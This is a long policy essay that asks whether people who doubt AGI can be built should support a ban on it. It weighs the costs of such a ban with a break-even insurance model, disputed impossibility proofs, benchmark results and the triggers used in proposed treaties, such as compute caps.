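# Is a ban on AGI cheap insurance for people who think AGI is impossible?

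## The claim that a ban costs skeptics nothing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The best-known campaign statement on superintelligence describes it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Several large AI companies say they are trying to build it. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can, how soon, and whether the two terms refer to anything definite.

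Stop advocates, people who campaign for a legal prohibition on building AGI or superintelligence, mostly speak to audiences who fear that it is coming. The argument for skeptics is that if nobody can build such a system, they lose nothing from a law against building it, and the law protects them if they are wrong. Skeptics here include people who think AGI is impossible, people who think the idea is incoherent because intelligence is not one measurable quantity, and people who think only that AGI will not come from present methods or in the foreseeable future.

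### Two loose definitions

Definitions of AGI vary a good deal. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), debated a ban in late 2025 with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the debate, released as *Superintelligence*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Tegmark mentioned a definition he had worked out with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others. It put OpenAI's GPT-4 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 57%. Ball said the Action Plan avoids the words "AGI" and "superintelligence" because "it's really hard to know that we're talking about the same thing".

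FLI itself is also inconsistent about what counts as superintelligence. Its statement uses the phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin uses "most cognitive tasks" in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's launch release. A system that beat everyone at most tasks and failed badly at the rest would be superintelligent under the second wording but not the first. A skeptic can consistently think the first kind of system impossible and expect the second within a decade. Ball himself guesses that by roughly 2030 a system will have largely solved mathematics and will write code and reason about law better than any person, and he asks how that would not count as superintelligence.

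### Who wants a ban

FLI, founded in 2014, organised the statement. In March 2023 it had published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants an international halt, and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence. Stop AI, a protest group, demands a permanent ban on AGI. PauseAI, a network of volunteers, instead wants a ban on more powerful general AI systems until people know how to make them provably safe and have them under democratic control, according to its *FAQ*.

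The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public firmly supports building it. A short note above the statement lists the concerns behind it, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties, national security risks and human extinction.

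The first signatories included AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's National Security Advisor Susan Rice, right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The letter had about 32,000 signatures soon after its launch and 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

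These people signed for different reasons. Tegmark says that Mullen worried about loss of control as a security threat, that figures from Bannon to the US senator Bernie Sanders worried about workers living on handouts, and that many faith leaders thought the project an affront to human dignity. They also disagree about what they signed. In the launch release, Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, the former UK Defence Secretary Des Browne, who also signed, treats it as a prohibition and asks Britain to legislate one.

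FLI also polled 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, using "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI for roughly what others call AGI and superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% wanted companies either to wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and can be controlled before building it, or never to build it. For expert-level AI the figure was 57%, including the 17% of all respondents who chose "never". About 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible.

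Tegmark claims, based on that last number, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, since the 95% would include anyone who was unsure. FLI is also a party to the dispute. Gallup asked a milder question and found that 80% of US adults favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9% put speed first. But someone can want such rules and still oppose a ban.

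The 64% in the polling is little guide to what skeptics want, because it comes from a public that largely expects superhuman AI. In the Future of Life Institute's full survey report (2025), a majority of respondents expect someone to develop it, and about half expect it within five years.

Proposals for a ban have since moved from open letters to legislatures. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September 2026 that bills in the US and the UK sought a ban. Later that month Sanders introduced such a bill in the Senate, and Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) noted that it would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place. A House version followed a day later. Both went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and neither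 has become law. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January. Skeptics may therefore have to take a position on a specific bill fairly soon.

### The argument, premise by premise

In steps, the case for skeptics goes like this:

1. Nobody can build AGI.
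2. A ban on building AGI therefore takes away nothing that anyone could have had.
3. Skeptics may be wrong about the first premise, and AGI, if someone did build it, could do enormous harm.
4. So skeptics should accept the ban.

The first and third premises can be consistent, even though they seem to contradict each other. The skeptic believes the first and, in accepting the third, admits that her beliefs can be false. She then compares two ways the world might turn out.

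| | AGI turns out to be impossible | AGI turns out to be possible |
|---|---|---|
| With a ban | Whatever the ban itself costs | The ban prevents or delays AGI, with its harms and its benefits |
| Without a ban | No cost | Someone may build AGI, with whatever follows |

If the ban's cost in the left-hand column is exactly zero, the skeptic loses nothing by supporting the ban when she is right and gains something when she is wrong. Decision theorists call this weak dominance, meaning that one option is never worse than the other and is sometimes better. The argument works whether she puts the chance of AGI at one in ten or one in a billion, which makes it attractive to put to someone who refuses to give a probability at all.

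The argument assumes that a ban would be the better choice if AGI is possible, and people who think it is possible disagree widely about that. In their debate, Tegmark put the probability that humans lose control of superintelligence at over 90% if nothing like a drug regulator for AI exists. Ball put the probability of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. Someone who shares Ball's view might regard a successful ban as a loss, since it would block any cures and discoveries such a system could bring. The argument therefore applies to skeptics who also think that AGI, if it came, would probably go badly without a ban. Many skeptics may think so, but doubting that AGI is possible doesn't imply it.

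The bigger problem is the assumption that a ban has no costs. If AGI is impossible, a ban takes away no AGI, but someone still has to write definitions, inspect, license and punish. The law may also catch other AI systems. A skeptic who has no use for large AI systems may say she loses nothing she values, but other people may value what the law catches.

If a parliament banned perpetual-motion machines, nobody would lose one, because they are impossible to build. But if the government enforced the ban by licensing every flywheel above a certain weight, makers of ordinary flywheels would have to pay fees, wait for permits and abandon some designs.

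A ban on AGI likewise has to apply to something that exists. It needs a trigger, the fact that makes an activity illegal, which could be a system's abilities, the developer's aim, the computing power used, or the research topic. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the open question of what policy would stop AGI research specifically rather than slow AI in general.

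Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) that the only effective ban would stop all related research and pull the leading systems from the market. He says no clear test separates today's systems from superintelligent ones, or research aimed at superintelligence from other advanced AI research. This probably claims too much, because legislators often draw rough lines and accept some errors on either side. But even a ban with rough lines would take something away from skeptics. PauseAI, for example, says that almost all existing AI would stay legal under its proposal and that most of the next models will probably not be an existential threat, yet it would still forbid the largest general-purpose ones. Skeptics who find those models useful would lose access to them.

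Tegmark's partial answer is to leave superintelligence undefined in law and require companies to demonstrate that a powerful system will not, for example, help terrorists make bioweapons or overthrow the government. Riskier classes of system would face stricter requirements. He says this would noticeably slow only the race to superintelligence, because nobody could yet make the safety case for it. He may be right, and the ban would then impose little burden, but every developer of a powerful system would still have to prepare a safety case, whether or not superintelligence is possible.

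### What advocates have actually written

The nearest published version of the argument comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and signed the Statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (October 2025), he points out that the Statement's loudest critics strongly believe superintelligence will not arrive within the next few years. He argues that "any reasonable implementation would not pause or substantially impact AI development" during those years. One of the critics he means is Sriram Krishnan, who called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter but also said he does not expect AGI any time soon.

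This is a fair point about consistency. If you think nobody is close to superintelligence, you can't easily also think that a ban on it would stop the industry tomorrow. But Mowshowitz is writing about people who think superintelligence won't come soon, not people who think it is impossible. His point covers only a few years, one of which has already passed. It also depends on the word "reasonable". He reads the statement as forbidding actions with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, and somebody has to estimate that chance. A skeptic would put it at zero for every project, but the regulator's estimate would decide what is banned, and a regulator who believes in superintelligence might put it well above zero for the next large model.

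The stronger version, "impossible, therefore free", is hard to find in print under any advocate's name, and it shouldn't be attributed to anyone without a quotation. The best-known advocates make more careful claims. Bengio comes close to the third premise in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he says that with stakes this high we should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it has no bearing on what a ban costs.

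In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a ban on research towards smarter-than-human AI would make little difference to the power of governments, but that banning a technology is a serious matter and the bar should not be low (*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*). They also write that better verification could "decrease the cost of halting AI development" by letting a wider set of activities continue (*Can a technology really be stopped?*), which implies that they don't think the cost is zero. They argue that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify the cost, which is a good form of argument but requires the reader to believe in the danger.

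### Premium and cover

Once the ban has any cost, the dominance argument fails and the ban looks more like insurance. People can doubt that their house will burn down and still reasonably insure it, because the loss would be large and the premium is small. Here the premium is everything the ban costs if AGI turns out to be impossible, and the cover is the expected loss the ban would prevent if AGI turns out to be possible. A skeptic can likewise insure against something she thinks very unlikely, but she now has to ask how unlikely it is and how much the ban costs.

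A ban differs from fire insurance in ways that mostly make the skeptic's decision harder. Insurance pays out after a fire, whereas a ban is supposed to prevent the loss, so its protection depends on whether it works, including in other countries. A householder knows the premium before signing and pays it herself. The burden of a ban depends on wording that legislators may not have drafted yet, and much of it would fall on researchers and users who never agreed to it. A householder can also let her policy lapse at the end of the year, while the Statement's prohibition lasts until its exit condition is met.

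Skeptics who think a ban would do real harm give four reasons. A law against AGI would lend official support to the industry's claim that it is about to build AGI. It would discourage useful research that resembles the banned kind. It would distract regulators from the harms AI is causing now. And it would give states new powers to inspect and punish, a worry Ball shares when he warns of a government-sanctioned monopoly on the research.

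A skeptic first has to decide how sure she is, and whether she thinks AGI will never arrive or just won't arrive soon. Next she has to work out what the ban would actually forbid in a world without AGI, since all its drawbacks depend on that. She can then consider those drawbacks, starting with hype and distraction, followed by lost research and state power. After that she should ask whether rules that assume nothing about AGI would give similar protection with fewer drawbacks. Only then can she weigh the ban's drawbacks against the protection it offers.

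## Decide how sure you are that AGI cannot be built

People who say "AGI is impossible" differ widely in how sure they are. Some would bet against it at good odds, while others think it is as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine. The difference matters if a ban has drawbacks, because they may be worth accepting to avoid a one-in-twenty risk but not a one-in-a-billion risk.

### The break-even rule

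The decision depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that someone can build AGI.
- *L* is the loss to expect if someone builds it and no ban is in force.
- *r* is the share of that loss that a ban would prevent, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).
- *C* is what the ban costs.

Without a ban, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a ban it is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, plus *C*. Supporting the ban pays when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

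*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The left side is the cover. Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the break-even probability, *C*/(*rL*). If, for illustration, a ban costs a thousandth of what AGI would destroy and would prevent half of the destruction, the break-even probability is 0.001/0.5, or 1 in 500. A skeptic should then support the ban if they give AGI a 1% chance, but not if they give it 1 in 10,000.

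The rule assumes that the ban costs the same whether or not AGI is possible, so *L* has to be the harms of AGI minus the benefits that a ban would block. For someone who expects AGI to do more good than harm, *L* is negative and no value of *p* makes the ban worthwhile. The rule also assumes that if people can build AGI, they will unless someone stops them, which seems fair while several large companies are trying. Finally, *r* may be small. If a ban prevents only a tenth of the loss because some countries ignore it, the break-even probability is ten times what it would be for a ban that works perfectly.

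If *p* is exactly zero, the insurance is worth nothing, however terrible AGI would be. The argument then works only if *C* is zero or less. *C* can be below zero only if the ban does some good unrelated to AGI, such as restraining companies the skeptic distrusts anyway. The insurance is therefore worth least to the skeptics who are surest that AGI is impossible, even though they seem the natural audience for a free ban.

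How low *p* should be depends on what exactly the skeptic is denying.

### Is AGI an incoherent idea?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, are probably the best-known critics of the term "AGI". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls it "a vague signifier" and collects definitions that have little in common. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition. Under a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, the test was whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit.

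Other critics make similar complaints. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls AGI a "highly contested topic" and says that it makes for bad research goals, partly because it creates an illusion of consensus. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, treats AGI as an illusion in a paper also called *The Myth of AGI*.

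A skeptic can reasonably put *p* at zero if "AGI" means nothing at all, because then "someone builds AGI" isn't a possible event. But showing that a word is vague doesn't show that it is meaningless. Bender told KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, that "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies either, yet companies build and sell things under that name. She and Hanna are also more careful about AGI than people who cite them sometimes are. In *AGI* (2025), an episode of their podcast, Bender calls it "not inevitable nor possibly even real", which leaves some room for doubt.

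One reply is to define AGI coherently. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines it formally as a property of a system relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks and a budget of resources. It rejects definitions that require competence at every possible task, because a guarantee of competence without limits on the tasks is either unattainable or empty, and adding one task designed to defeat the system can change whether it counts as AGI. A skeptic who takes "general" to mean "at everything" may therefore be right that nobody will build AGI, but people aren't general in that sense either. If the definition specifies a mix of tasks, *p* depends on the mix and could be high for some mixes.

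The loss also doesn't depend on the term "AGI". Bengio thinks of AGI as a level of ability at which a system is at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. He thinks asking whether machines have "true" intelligence distracts from what they can do. A skeptic can drop the term and ask how likely someone is to build a system that can out-plan and out-hack every team trying to stop it. That question is clear enough, and a skeptic doesn't answer it by objecting that "AGI" is a muddled concept.

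Bender objects to this kind of move on the podcast, where she and Hanna read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within about two years. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that readers can replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands". Bender says the two are not interchangeable, because it matters whether people trust the output or recognise it as synthetic text. That's a good point about how people use chatbots, but a system that could shut down a power grid would do the same damage whether or not it understood what it was doing. Bender and Hanna would answer that such systems are science fiction. They may be right, but that is a claim about what engineers can achieve, and it needs its own evidence.

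### The intractability proof

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that AGI cannot be built in practice. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so an algorithm that behaves like a person exists. But they argue that finding it is computationally intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow so fast as situations get more complex that no realistic amount of either would be enough.

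Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a human. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her data are free of errors and bias, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She only has to find a program, below some maximum length, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and she doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. The researchers call this task AI-by-Learning. They argue that real engineers face a harder task, because their data are messier and they want far better results.

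They then use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get a source of data in which each item is a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. You are also told that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara (2022) showed that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve it in general, on the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.

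The proof goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its data to *M*, with the bit strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program that *M* produces on fresh data. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.
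5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So *M* can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. So even they consider AGI possible in principle, though infeasible in practice.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a flaw in the second step. *M* was supposed to learn human behaviour, but Perfect-vs-Chance data can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. One example is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is very hard to reverse. *M* might work well on human behaviour and fail on data like that. The proof would work if *M* had to learn from every possible source, but researchers have long known that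 no method can do this, and AGI doesn't require it.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in it with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that this task is intractable, yet researchers trained a network to do it in 2012. Substituting the trivial task of sorting pictures into dark and bright ones gives the same result.

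Human behaviour has a lot of structure that arbitrary data lack. For example, people playing chess mostly follow its rules. Learning methods also have inductive biases, which are built-in assumptions that suit some kinds of data. These can make a problem manageable even if a blind search would be hopeless. The image networks of 2012 succeeded partly because their design suited natural images.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm by hand, so human behaviour includes some unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and rely on pen and paper. Learning may become easier if the data includes the written steps. If the steps are left out, the task may become as artificial as predicting a coded message without the key.

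*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts Blum and Rivest's 1992 proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tiny network, with two hidden units and one output, can fit a given set of examples. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it is about the worst case, and the data engineers actually use may be much easier. The paper also points out that training may not find the right settings even if a network could in theory do a task, so the skeptic's underlying worry is still reasonable.

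Guerzhoy's objection looks correct to me in substance, and it means the theorem doesn't establish what van Rooij and colleagues say it does, though he doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is feasible. Even if someone repairs the proof, the theorem is only about AI that behaves like a human. The danger a ban would insure against comes from AI that is good at things, and AI can be good at something without doing it the way humans do, just as chess programs beat every human without playing like one.

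Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and call AGI "mathematically impossible". They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They emphasise environments that are open-ended and non-ergodic, where past averages are a poor guide to what comes next. But a machine might not need a model of a whole person to do a person's work. People also get by in such environments without predicting them well, so a machine that only has to match people may not need to predict them well either.

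A skeptic who finds one of these arguments convincing still has to allow for a mistake in it. Suppose she is 95% sure the argument is sound, and thinks AGI would have a 20% chance if it isn't. Then *p* is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. For *p* to be as low as one in a billion, she would need more confidence in the argument than people usually have even in published mathematics, and this proof has already drawn a serious objection.

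### Doubts about the method and the date

Many prominent skeptics claim only that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, won't lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, doesn't consider these models a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). That same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*.

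This view has, or recently had, wide support among researchers. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the models of 2026.

But *p* covers every method. A skeptic who gives language models no chance and all other methods a 20% chance has a *p* of 0.2, far above most break-even points anyone would propose. It's also hard to say where current methods end. Bengio argues that nobody can be sure AGI won't come from adding some trick to them, and suggests combining the knowledge and language skills of GPT-4 with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. LeCun's view is a reason to doubt the companies' schedules, and perhaps a ban aimed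 only at language models, but it isn't a reason to put *p* near zero.

The same goes for people who think AGI is possible but far off. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, counts a system as AGI only if it beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happens. Someone with those views has a high *p* but expects a long wait for AGI.

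If a ban costs *c* a year and AGI is *T* years away, supporters pay roughly *c* × *T* before it protects anyone, so the break-even probability rises with the delay. A skeptic who is confident that AGI is fifty years away could sensibly propose passing the law in forty years. Bengio answers that laws, regulators and treaties can take years or decades to set up, and that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. He adds that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, himself included, didn't expect its abilities for decades. That error makes it risky to plan around a date, although researchers may not err in the same direction again and Bengio accepts that progress could stall.

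### What recent gains do to near-certainty

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test, and scores from the standard one are the fairest to compare.

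Recent benchmark results also suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026). If specialists who believe AGI is possible underestimate progress, a skeptic who expects even less of it should probably be less sure that AGI cannot be built.

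How much she should change her mind depends on the probability she first gave to AGI being possible. Suppose she thinks gains like those on ARC-AGI-3 are ten times as likely if AGI is possible as if it isn't. If she began at 1%, she should now be at about 9%. If she began at one in a billion, she should now be at about one in a hundred million, which makes no practical difference. So the benchmark should barely change the view of someone who was already nearly certain that AGI is impossible, and the main question is whether she had good grounds for that certainty.

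Skeptics have serious objections to the benchmarks. Landgrebe and Smith say that prominent tests suffer from contamination, where test material ends up in the training data, from flawed construction, and from companies optimising for the score. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that claims of human-likeness tend to fail under stricter testing, and that a model can keep beating the previous record while remaining very far from human performance. Astra's results partly support these worries. On the same day that it scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. Changing the surrounding software raised the score by 37 points, which suggests that no single score is a clean measure of general intelligence. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

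I find this convincing as a reply to anyone who says that AGI has arrived or is certain to, but it's much weaker support for the claim that AGI is impossible. Flawed tests are a reason to doubt an AI's high scores, but they can't show that no future AI will be generally intelligent. The argument also risks making the skeptic's position untestable. Van Rooij and colleagues write that if you think your AI is very human-like, you aren't testing it critically enough. If every good result only shows that the test was too easy, the skeptic's confidence rests entirely on the theory, which is the part that has drawn objections.

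### Pascal's mugging

A skeptic might accept all this, settle on some tiny *p*, and still feel that the rule is unfair, because for any *p* above zero, a large enough *L* justifies any ban at any price. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is enough to justify the ban.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a reward. You don't believe him, but he can always name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Almost everyone thinks you should keep the wallet. The argument for handing it over would also support banning any other activity if somebody can describe an unlikely way for it to cause a catastrophe.

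Bengio has two replies to the older version of the objection, Pascal's wager. The first is that the probabilities aren't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. The second reply is that the losses needn't be infinite, because AI could do unacceptable but limited harm well before that point. The second is more useful here, because a skeptic already knows that she disagrees with many AI researchers. Their estimates might persuade her to raise her own, but she can't simply adopt them.

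It helps to treat *L* as very large but finite, because a small enough *p* can then make the insurance worthless. A ban might also have its own remote catastrophes, such as blocking a tool that would have stopped a pandemic, or giving a future dictator a ready-made surveillance system. Anyone who counts a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster from AGI in favour of the ban has to count similarly remote risks from the ban against it, and nobody can say with any confidence which risks are larger.

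When *p* is that small, the answer depends mostly on digits the skeptic has made up. She has no evidence that distinguishes one in a million from one in a billion, yet the ban's expected benefit is a thousand times larger at one in a million. If she is that sure, it makes more sense to treat *p* as zero and judge the ban only by its downsides. If she can't honestly put *p* below about 1%, she faces an ordinary insurance decision rather than a Pascal's mugging, and has to weigh the ban's protection against its downsides.

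## Read what the ban would forbid if AGI never arrives

The Statement on Superintelligence names an outcome to prevent but doesn't specify which acts to prohibit. Lawmakers would have to choose, and their choice would largely determine how much the ban restricts if AGI is impossible. In that case, nobody could break a law against possessing AGI, but many people could break a law against large training runs, because companies use them to make today's chatbots and coding tools.

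Three detailed proposals show which triggers drafters choose for a ban. The first is MIRI's, which has two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer version that puts the United States and China in charge. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes national rules first and a treaty later. Aguirre is FLI's executive director but was writing for himself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft that is now mainly of historical interest. All three proposals combine several triggers, which are easier to judge one at a time.

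### A ban on abilities

MIRI defines superintelligence as any AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". If no such AI is possible, a law banning only that would restrict nobody and do almost no harm. The free-insurance argument would almost work for such a law.

Other definitions cover much weaker systems. Miotti's treaty would prohibit developing or using AGI, meaning AI with human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". A strict regulator could have argued that GPT-4, already on sale in 2023, met this definition. Aguirre lists OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, as "human-competitive" systems, and gives weak AGI as a related term. People who call AGI impossible usually mean something far more demanding, so a ban on AGI in Miotti's sense might outlaw existing chatbots even if the AGI they have in mind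 never arrives.

Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that match top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, a standard he says no human meets. But his licensing scheme uses looser ratings:

- *Autonomy* is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks without much oversight, as self-driving cars do.
- *Generality* is strong if it handles a wide range of tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, as GPT-4 does.
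- *Intelligence* is strong if it matches human experts at what it does best. His examples include OpenAI's o3 and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

A developer needs no permission to train a system that is strong in only one of these. If it is strong in two, the developer must register it. If it is strong in all three, a government must approve the safety plan before training starts. Before release, the developer must also guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below a set level and show that the system has a kill switch nobody can remove.

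Today's coding agents work through long tasks with little supervision, so they plausibly rate as strong in all three. A skeptic who thinks they are nowhere near AGI can still find them in the tier that Aguirre labels AGI, so she should judge the ban by the abilities it lists rather than by the label. Unless the ability threshold is set above everything she expects engineers to build, the ban would forbid some systems she expects to be built, even if AGI never arrives.

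### A ban on trying

A law could also punish attempts to build AGI. Under the first article of MIRI's proposed treaty, countries would promise not to "seek to develop" superintelligence. This aim would sometimes be easy to prove. Aguirre notes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all started with the goal of building AGI.

If AGI is impossible, a ban on aiming to build it would apply to developers who are bound to fail. Some skeptics wouldn't mind, but those developers also make products that work. Two companies could train identical models on identical chips, and only the one whose founder talks about superintelligence would break the law. That founder would presumably stop talking about it, so a ban on aims alone would be easy to dodge and would burden companies little.

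International law already has a rule of this kind. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Scher and colleagues point out that it isn't written to prevent anyone from making such a weapon by accident. They think a treaty on superintelligence must prevent accidental creation, because nobody knows which step would produce superintelligence.

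MIRI's draft creates a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation aims to create superintelligence. A weather service that trained too large a forecasting model without a permit would legally be seeking superintelligence, even if everyone who works there thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. The clause includes no way to rebut the presumption, so in practice the trigger is the amount of computing power used.

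### A ban on large computations

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit systems by ability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before its developers train it. They limit computing power instead because it is easier to define and measure. They count it in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions, and write the totals as powers of ten, so 10²⁴ is 1 followed by 24 zeros.

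The proposed caps differ by up to a factor of a thousand. MIRI's texts and Miotti's 2023 treaty set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Aguirre sets it at 10²⁷. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for a "Compute Pause Button", sets it at 10²⁵, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals. Four of the eight leave the number open.

The table compares those caps with some well-known systems. The DeepSeek and gpt-oss figures come from Scher and colleagues, and the GPT-4 and AlphaFold figures follow from Aguirre's. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

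| System | Training compute (FLOP, estimated) | Over 10²⁴? | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁷? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 2 × 10²⁰ | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | No |

The consequences of exceeding a cap also vary. Miotti's treaty would have prohibited the "possession and use" of systems above its cap, as well as their development. GPT-4 was twenty times over the cap, so governments that signed in 2023 would have had to take it away from its users, which is a large loss whatever one thinks about AGI.

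MIRI would ban only new training above the cap, so people could keep using the 50 to 100 models that, according to Scher and colleagues, had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Developers could do little to update those models, though, because the draft limits further training of an old model to 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-V3. Skeptics who like today's chatbots would keep them, but the chatbots would slowly go out of date.

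MIRI's rules also apply well below the cap. Developers must report any training run above 10²² FLOP in advance and hand over their code. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that data centres use for AI. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, a run is approved if the new agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. The stricter proposal from Scher and colleagues requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and limits developers to techniques on an approved list.

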